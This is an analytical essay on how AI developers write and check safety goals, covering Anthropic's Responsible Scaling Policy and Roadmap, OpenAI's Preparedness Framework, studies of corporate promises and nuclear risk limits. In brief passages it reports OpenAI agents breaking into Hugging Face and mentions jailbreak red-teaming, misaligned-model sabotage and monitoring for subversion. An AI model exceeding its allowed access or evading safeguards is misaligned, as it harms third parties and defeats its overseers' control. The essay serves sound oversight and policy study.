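# How AI developers should state safety goals and the risks that could defeat them

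## What kinds of safety goal do AI developers publish?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish documents on how they intend to keep those models from causing severe harm. The companies worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into critical computer networks, or act against its developer's wishes. Most of the commitments in these documents are voluntary, meaning that no law requires them and the developer can change them on its own.

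A safety goal is a published statement of a safety result that a developer aims to achieve, or of safety work it aims to complete. Safety goals range from a hope that researchers will solve the technical problems of AI safety to a plan to publish a policy paper by 15 January. Anyone checking whether a company kept its word has to treat these two very differently.

### The basic terms

AI developers usually publish their safety goals in a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves.

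Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger protections when a model reaches them. OpenAI sets one at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give.

An if-then commitment ties a threshold to a promise. If a model can do X, the developer will have protection Y in place or stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with an example, a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels.

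A risk threshold is the highest level of risk, expressed as likelihood and severity of harm, that a developer or a society will accept. A hypothetical example is a ceiling of one chance in 100,000 per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Risk thresholds concern what may happen in the world once safeguards are in place, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model can do. Companies do not always keep to this distinction. Meta's framework uses the term "risk thresholds" but defines the high and moderate ones by how much a model helps someone towards a threat scenario, which makes them capability thresholds.

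The last kind is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows much of this form. Its chapter on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also lists ways the argument might be wrong.

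### From 2023 to the current versions

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic released the first one that September, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

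These twelve documents differ so much that knowing a company has a safety framework tells an outsider fairly little. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for withholding a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework deals largely with risks such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, while Anthropic and OpenAI focus on catastrophes.

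Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 in METR's December 2025 count. OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. It wrote there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and it was still using the Preparedness Framework to judge new models that August.

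Anthropic revises its policy far more often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the changelog lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

### Anthropic's policy since version 3

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

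The core of the new policy is a table with three columns. In the left column Anthropic lists four capability thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop novel weapons of that kind
- misaligned AI systems in positions where they could carry out sabotage with lasting effects
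- AI that automates, or dramatically speeds up, research in key fields, starting with AI research itself

The middle column lists the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what anyone else does, and the right column lists its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's own plans can fall well short of what it recommends for the industry, as the table's row on novel weapons shows. Anthropic plans to extend its existing "ASL-3" protections (filters that block dangerous content, access controls, and security measures against theft of the model) to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry go much further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably or to do catastrophic damage with a stolen model. Anthropic expects this to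 require security of roughly level SL4 on a scale drawn up by RAND, a US research institute. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, so it has taken the unusual step of publishing what it believes would be enough without promising to do it.

Two new series of documents accompany the table. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, the protections in place and the risk that remains after them, and must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate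 oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what rivals' models and other tools already pose. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions, though the Trust can ask for a review at any time.

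Observers disagreed about the rewrite. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the loss of the unilateral promise to slow down or stop in a list of complaints, which Zvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The research centre GovAI thinks, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice.

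### Five kinds of statement

Published safety statements fall into five kinds, according to what they ask of the developer.

The broadest safety goals name an outcome. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five "pillars". The first is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the second is that safety is a universal practice backed by law. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei separates outcomes that the company controls from those it can reach only together with other people, organisations and governments. Goals worded this way set a direction without a date or measure, so a reader can argue about progress but will struggle to show that the company has failed.

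A capability threshold paired with a required response is a more definite kind of goal. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", the minimal abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path, and sorts them into misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The response tends to be the weaker part. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. A critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replies that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and that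 the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force, because a precise threshold is worth little if the developer alone decides, by a standard it has not spelled out, when its safeguards are good enough.

Another kind of goal is a piece of work with a deadline. For example, Anthropic's Roadmap of 19 October 2026 includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). After the deadline, anyone will be able to check whether the framework exists, but Anthropic could meet every deadline of this type while the risk from its models increased.

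A judgement of present risk belongs in the list, though it is not strictly an aim, because a threshold has no effect until someone decides whether a model has reached it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then unreleased. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain judgements of the same kind at much greater length.

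It can be unclear what such judgements cover. On 9 November, in the technical document accompanying its newest model, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met its automated-research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The next day, it amended the prospectus for its share offering to report that the company had met the threshold. It had decided this "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the company's expected course, but a reader who saw only one of them would be misled.

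Finally, a developer may recommend something to the whole industry, which binds nobody, including the developer. The right-hand column of Anthropic's table contains recommendations of this kind, and so does *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation built on five principles, which Mathur lists in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and measures to control the pace of development. The same essay contains plans that Anthropic has made for itself, such as a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on later ones, as CNA reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Because developers mix different kinds of goal within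 one document, readers have to work out which kind each sentence states.

### What publishing is supposed to achieve

Anthropic (2026) gives the fullest account of why a company would publish goals like these. The post introduced version 3 and assessed the preceding two and a half years.

One purpose of a published safety goal is to make the company's own staff act. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function". If a safeguard is a condition for launching a model, people across the organisation have a reason to finish it. Anthropic (2026) adds in its Roadmap that many safety projects need departments to coordinate across reporting lines, and hopes that a public goal will help them do it. As its main evidence, the company says the ASL-3 standard led it to build better filters against weapons-related content. This is plausible, but it is Anthropic's own account, and nobody can observe what the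 engineers would have built without the policy.

Publication also lets outsiders judge a developer's safety claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could disagree this specifically only because Anthropic had written down both a threshold and a verdict. METR also had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, which ordinary readers do not have.

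Anthropic also hopes to set an example for other developers, which it calls a "race to the top". It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic caused, since METR was promoting the idea and the Seoul commitments also encouraged it. Amodei describes one mechanism. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice to look like a good fit. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for more powerful AI at the same time, and that the "top" it offers them is still inadequate. GovAI hopes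 that other developers will copy the Roadmaps and Risk Reports, but fears that some will instead use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

The remaining purpose is to prepare regulation. Anthropic can point to some success, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks that resemble the voluntary ones. But it says safety discussions at the US federal level have not yet made much progress.

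A single statement can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons had the intended effect on its staff, and the company activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would yield evidence strong enough to persuade rivals and governments to act too, but this largely failed. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, yet passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company can respond to such doubt by adding safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did, but it is much harder to persuade others to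 do the same.

The same split can appear when a developer decides against a goal. In May 2026 Anthropic decided not to set a new dated goal on how long it keeps customers' data, because it judged that other internal processes would drive the work well enough. That may be a good reason for staff, but people outside the company cannot see those processes. They got no target date, only an assurance that Anthropic would explain its thinking publicly.

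## What makes a safety goal possible to check?

Without a target date, nobody outside Anthropic can say whether its work on data retention is late. A date is only one of the things an outsider needs, though. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommend that every commitment specify the goal itself and the evidence that would be enough to show completion. Someone also has to judge that evidence, and companies change their plans. A goal that an outsider can check therefore needs six parts:

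- **A result:** what will be true if the company succeeds, such as "our own testers find weaknesses that outsiders miss"
- **A measure:** the number or observation that stands for the result
- **A date:** when the company expects to get there
- **A test of completion:** the value of the measure, or the finished document, that counts as success
- **A judge:** the person who applies the test, and what that person is able to see
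- **A rule for revision:** when the company may change the goal, and what it has to publish if it does

Precise wording makes even small failures visible. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

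Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months. It argued that the three extra days had produced better tests, and that it needed more flexibility in its policy. This is a fair point against very exact goals, since punishing a company for taking three more days over a test does little for safety. But Anthropic also loosened a rule after breaching it, which is why the conditions for revising a rule matter as much as the deadline it sets.

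### Work done and results achieved

A safety goal can be to do some work, such as writing a report or starting a project, or to achieve a result, such as filters that attackers can no longer get past. Work is easier to check and mostly within a company's control, but the company can finish all of it without becoming any safer.

A figure from Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 has this weakness. Mathur reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work was probably useful, but a reader can't tell from the count how serious the issues were, how many remain, or whether a skilled attacker would now find it harder to steal a model. Amodei added that AI-driven searches were finding problems on this scale across the industry, so a high count may partly reflect better search tools.

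A company can meet a goal for results without achieving the goal's purpose. For example, a developer that wants filters that are hard to beat might count the successful attacks that outside testers report. That count will fall if the filters improve, but it will also fall if the developer cuts the testers' rewards and they lose interest. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Once people have a reason to change a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to track.

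### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Roadmap is a good place to test these ideas because the company keeps a public record of what happened to each goal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists former goals with their successive wordings and an explanation of how each ended. The current page, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), logs twelve changes between 2 April and 19 October 2026. Five of the goals Anthropic set in February are no longer on the list.

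| Goal set on 19 February 2026 | Original date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April; follow-up goals "broadly achieved" by 30 September, after one date moved |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Share policy proposals with policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled, according to an update of 8 July |
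| Uphold Claude's Constitution, the document on how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly carried out |
| Find weaknesses in its filters as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic has five dated goals that remain open. It plans to publish a policy proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December 2026 and its framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. By 1 January 2027, it wants a system that needs little or no human involvement to investigate attacks. By the same date, it wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for signs of trouble. By 1 July 2027, it aims to make "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

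An outsider could check some of these goals far more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a policy proposal exists. To check the security goal, an outsider would need the list of improvements and the number completed, and would have to decide what fraction counts as a strong majority.

### The red-teaming goal, from wording to completion

Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find the weak points. Anthropic already runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find "jailbreaks", or ways to get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal red-teaming method that would match or exceed the combined findings of its bounty participants. The goal covered the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons by screening a model's inputs and outputs. As the test of completion, Anthropic promised to report whether its internal findings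 were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

This goal is good by the standards of published safety goals. It specifies a result, a comparison between Anthropic's own testers and an outside group, a date, and a test. Anthropic said it wanted the method because it expected to face attackers more sophisticated than its bounty could imitate, and hoped to stay ahead of even state-sponsored teams.

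On 19 October Anthropic announced that it had completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties Anthropic ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired each of eight bounty questions with three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

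This looks like a real success, and the speed alone would be valuable. Still, the evidence is narrower than the goal. The February wording covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes covers only biological ones. Beating the best submission on each question also doesn't show that the system can match what hundreds of people find together, because a crowd may find many unrelated weaknesses while a single system keeps finding variations on one. Anthropic doesn't explain in its update how it decided that one jailbreak was better than another. It promises a fuller blog post, but at the time of the announcement outsiders had only a paragraph to go on.

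A system could meet this measure without achieving the goal's purpose, because it might outperform bounty participants and still not keep pace with a state intelligence service. Anthropic was careful about this in February, when it wrote only that the method "could" put it in a position to stay ahead. The goal also covers only finding weaknesses. It doesn't require Anthropic to fix them within any set time, although attackers are worse off only once they are fixed.

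### The goals that moved or went away

The February version of Anthropic's long-term security research goal required only that Anthropic choose and begin some "moonshot" projects by 1 April. On 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had begun two, and it set a deadline for each.

One project was a small-scale trial of what Anthropic's main systems would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks. Its first phase, due on 15 May, was an inventory of the necessary components with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. The other was a prototype, due on 30 September, that would "provably" sign a model's outputs. Anthropic could then confirm which weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) had produced them, which would make it easier to catch an intruder who secretly altered a model.

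On 5 May, ten days before the inventory was due, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September. It wanted to use the resources for its broader list of security improvements, which it expected to improve safety more. It also wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

These are sensible reasons for changing a plan. Anthropic says that when it revises the Roadmap, it will strive not to make goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". But an outsider can't easily tell whether a project lost its staff to a better one or was going badly, because in both cases the company will have concluded that its people were more useful elsewhere.

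In October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the secure-systems goal. It had done more than it promised by building prototype environments and running work in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. Despite its doubts in May, it now planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had given little attention to physical security, and it didn't say directly whether it had finished the analysis of costs and timelines.

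For the signing project, Anthropic reported a working prototype that checks outputs on its live systems. It also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", saying the old name suggested a narrower approach than necessary. Anthropic may well be right about the engineering, but "provably" was the most demanding word in the April goal. A strict examiner would have asked whether the prototype offers proof or just strong assurance before marking the goal as achieved.

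Anthropic worded its data-retention goal so that it was very hard to fail. It promised to write an internal report by 1 April, and within six weeks either to publish a new goal or to announce that there would be none. Either decision would have counted as success. Anthropic kept its promise by finishing the report three days early and announcing on 5 May that there would be no new goal. Outsiders could confirm only that the announcement was on time, because the report was internal.

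A goal like this is still somewhat useful, since a company that has to announce "no" usually has to give a reason. The goal on the pace of AI development has the same structure. Anthropic will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it could meet the January deadline without producing a framework.

The alignment goal is the hardest to classify. Under "Upholding Claude's Constitution", Anthropic committed to keeping the public Constitution up to date, checking a representative sample of its training data against it, and assessing its models' behaviour systematically. It also committed to testing its own arguments about alignment thoroughly, probably by building deliberately misaligned models and checking whether its methods detected them. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic reported that it had kept the Constitution current and carried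 out the assessments, but had tested its arguments less extensively than intended. It had tried the training data check but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

Dropping a check that finds nothing can be sensible, but finding nothing can also mean that the check was too weak. Anthropic had limited this one to egregious inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect. It recorded the goal as "retired" without saying whether the goal had been met or missed. Anthropic is now reconsidering which alignment goals work best, and has promised only to keep the public Constitution up to date in the meantime. Its Roadmap has therefore had no dated alignment goal since October, even though the company regards misaligned AI as one of its main risks.

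### Who grades the Roadmap, and what redaction hides

Anthropic set these goals, did the work and announced the results. The Roadmap includes no outside grader. In version 3.0 of the policy, the sections on external review are under Risk Reports, not the Roadmap.

Some people inside the company can check more than the public can. Anthropic withholds parts of the Roadmap from the public to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers, but it gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An engineer who knows that a project failed could object if the company announced that it had succeeded. This safeguard depends on staff speaking up about their employer.

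Redaction is hard to avoid for security goals, because a precise list of missing protections would help a thief. But it removes detail from the goals where detail matters most. If Anthropic withholds part of a goal, the public can see that the target date changed but not whether the withheld part also became easier. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting a trusted outsider compare the full text with the result and publish a verdict without revealing the text.

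For now, the main penalty for missing a goal is embarrassment. GovAI notes Anthropic's statement that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi complains that these are public goals but not commitments, in a policy whose commitments aren't really commitments either. He accepts that having both firm and soft promises could be fine in principle. The archive does make missed goals easier to spot, because anyone can compare the February wording with the October claims. Anthropic even logged the correction of a mistyped date.

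### OpenAI's date for an automated researcher

The Information reported that in a livestream in autumn 2025, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes that researcher as a system that could set its own research questions.

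OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction and can handle some jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is fairly specific, but it doesn't include a required success rate. That omission matters because agents working on their own still fail at many shorter tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimates that in October such agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures don't contradict the claim, since an intern may have human help, but they don't establish it for tasks that take days.

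OpenAI states the safety side of the same goal much less precisely. It says it aims to build the researcher "safely" and have it work "under human supervision", but gives no measure for either in that sentence. In March 2028, readers will have some basis for arguing about whether the automated researcher exists, but they will find it far harder to argue about whether OpenAI built it safely unless OpenAI says beforehand what that would involve.

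OpenAI's November figures have the same imbalance. The company reports success rates, a measure of results, for research ability, but for safety it emphasizes effort. Documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. OpenAI attributes this to new hires and to researchers moving from other areas, and says that growth picked up after the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. More people working on safety is welcome, but working weeks don't measure what that work achieved.

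Safety is harder to measure than capability. A developer can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds, but a safety result is often the absence of a rare event. Developers can still make more exact claims about safety, and OpenAI has agreed to have some of them tested. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use", which Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes from the announcement. A developer could turn such a claim into a goal by adding a date and stating what evidence would refute it.

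### What studies of corporate promises have found

Single cases don't show how common these problems are, but three studies from 2025 give some idea. One scored the wording of AI safety frameworks, another looked for evidence that AI companies had kept earlier promises, and the third followed corporate climate targets to their deadlines.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The researchers, from SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion and marked down phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

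Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known solutions could make up much of the shortfall. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the commitments are often too vague for an observer to tell whether a company has kept them.

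The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company could write an excellent framework and then ignore it. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. The scores are also low partly because the researchers compared the companies with industries that have had decades to develop their practices. As the researchers disclose, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score does not cover the Roadmap.

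Wang and colleagues studied public evidence of how AI companies behaved. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting what their systems can do. The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised.

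The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they protect their models, and they had never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so the weights commitment fitted them poorly. Nor does a point show that a company did anything it wouldn't have done anyway. One indicator, for example, is whether a company "advances privacy", which almost any large company could document. The study is best read as a measure of how much the public can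 verify, and about half is not much for promises made to a government. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it.

AI safety goals are too new for anyone to have followed many of them to their deadlines, but climate targets are older. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used the main international database of corporate climate disclosures to identify 1,041 firms with a target to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it buys. Of these firms, 633 (61%) achieved their target and 88 (9%) failed. The targets of the other 320 (31%) "disappeared", meaning that the firms had not disclosed the outcome by 2021.

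Finnair, Finland's national airline, dropped a target this way. Its financial statements for 2020 didn't mention the target for that year, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Where the researchers could work out the result from a firm's published emissions, 63% of the disappeared targets would have been missed, though some firms may have replaced a dropped target with a more ambitious one. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

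Jiang and colleagues found that missing the targets had no significant effect on the firms' share prices, environmental ratings, tone of media coverage or number of shareholder proposals. Announcing the targets years earlier, however, had improved the firms' ratings and coverage. Twelve firms issued press releases about whether they had met their targets, and all twelve had.

This study does not directly address AI, and its findings could overstate or understate the problem for AI developers. A handful of developers under heavy press scrutiny would find it harder to drop a goal unnoticed than one of a thousand manufacturers and banks would. But a third of the emissions targets disappeared even though emissions are measured in tonnes by established methods, and safety goals have no such unit. Shirley Lu, one of the researchers, told Trellis that financial reporting works better because it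 has agreed accounting standards, legal enforcement of them, and independent experts who discuss the results. AI developers have very few agreed standards, so outside experts often have to argue about what a goal meant before they can argue about whether the company met it.

Anthropic's archive partly solves the problem of disappearing targets. Its alignment goal ended without a clear verdict, but Anthropic explained what it had and hadn't done. The climate study suggests that this kind of openness can hurt a company. Journalists covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Shares in two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell 4% to 6% relative to expectations around the time of the article, although two firms are far too few to prove a pattern. If AI developers face the same treatment, those that record their shortfalls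 will attract more criticism than those that publish vague goals and quietly drop them.

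## Can an acceptable level of risk be written as a number?

The closest equivalent in safety to a tonne of emissions is the chance of a stated harm over a period of time, such as one death per million people per year. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and shipping have used such numbers for decades, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same.

### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

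For many years, US nuclear regulators had no direct answer to the question "how safe is safe enough?" They made pessimistic assumptions about accidents, required several layers of protection, and then judged whether a plant posed undue risk, without calculating how likely an accident was. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method existed for calculating that likelihood for ordinary reactors until the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975.

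After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety philosophy better. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a set of trial limits in 1980. The NRC issued a policy statement in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted the final version in 1986.

The NRC attached two quantitative health objectives to its goals. The first is that an average person living near a plant should have a risk of dying soon after a reactor accident that is no more than 0.1% of the risk of sudden death from all the other accidents that Americans generally face. The second is that, for people in the area around the plant, the risk of dying from cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancer due to all other causes.

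Suppose other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year. The objective then allows a nuclear plant to add at most 5 in 10 million to its average neighbour's yearly risk of death. To check a plant, engineers estimate how often each type of accident would happen, multiply each estimate by the chance that the accident would kill a neighbour, and add up the results.

In practice, engineers mostly work with events earlier in the chain. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, reports that the most common measures are the frequency of damage to the reactor core and the frequency of large, early releases of radioactive material. The NRC (1999) called these "subsidiary objectives". The limit for core damage was one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the NRC (2000) noted that the advisory committee wanted to make it a fundamental goal. A limit per reactor does not cap the total across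 all reactors. A fleet of 100 that only just met it would average one core-damage accident per century.

The goals were also not legal limits. Travers (2001) told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy "was not a regulation". The policy mainly influenced the guidelines NRC staff use when they consider requiring changes to existing plants.

### What the nuclear regulators could count

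The NRC could write these goals because it had data on both the risk from nuclear plants and the risks it was comparing them with. It took the background risk from death statistics and used coal as the competing technology. The advisory committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours. It proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths, and ideally fewer than two. Engineers could estimate the nuclear plant's risk using years of operating experience and, after 1975, a method for calculating the likelihood and consequences of an accident.

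Because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures were still very hard to quantify, the committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the chance of a large fuel melt was much lower than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once fuel had melted, so that safety did not depend on one number.

AI developers can use the death statistics but lack most of the other evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that there is little data from past incidents, that why AI systems fail is poorly understood, and that models of how AI could lead to disaster are underdeveloped. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on people who might misuse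 them.

Two further differences make the nuclear methods hard to copy. A reactor runs for decades, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. Sabotage was also only one complication for the nuclear committee, but it is the central case in AI misuse. Attackers look for ways around a filter, which faulty equipment does not do.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and her colleagues at GovAI still recommend that AI companies set risk thresholds. They argue that a capability threshold is only a stand-in for what society cares about. The danger a model creates also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well prepared everyone else is. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm rather than how likely it was to, which can make thresholds too strict.

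Under their proposal, a developer would first state the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It would then build a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold. From then on, the developer would rely mainly on tests of the model's abilities, which are considerably less uncertain than estimates of risk. Capability thresholds would thus stand in for risk thresholds, roughly as core damage stands in for the NRC's health objectives.

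While risk estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outsiders present. It could even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggested was too lax, if it had good reason to distrust those estimates. This is sensible, but it also gives companies an excuse to ignore estimates they find inconvenient.

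A limit also needs a clear scope. US rocket launches used to have three separate risk limits of 30 in a million each, for debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three replaced them, which left the total about the same. A company that quoted only one of the old figures would have looked three times stricter without being any safer. The time period matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

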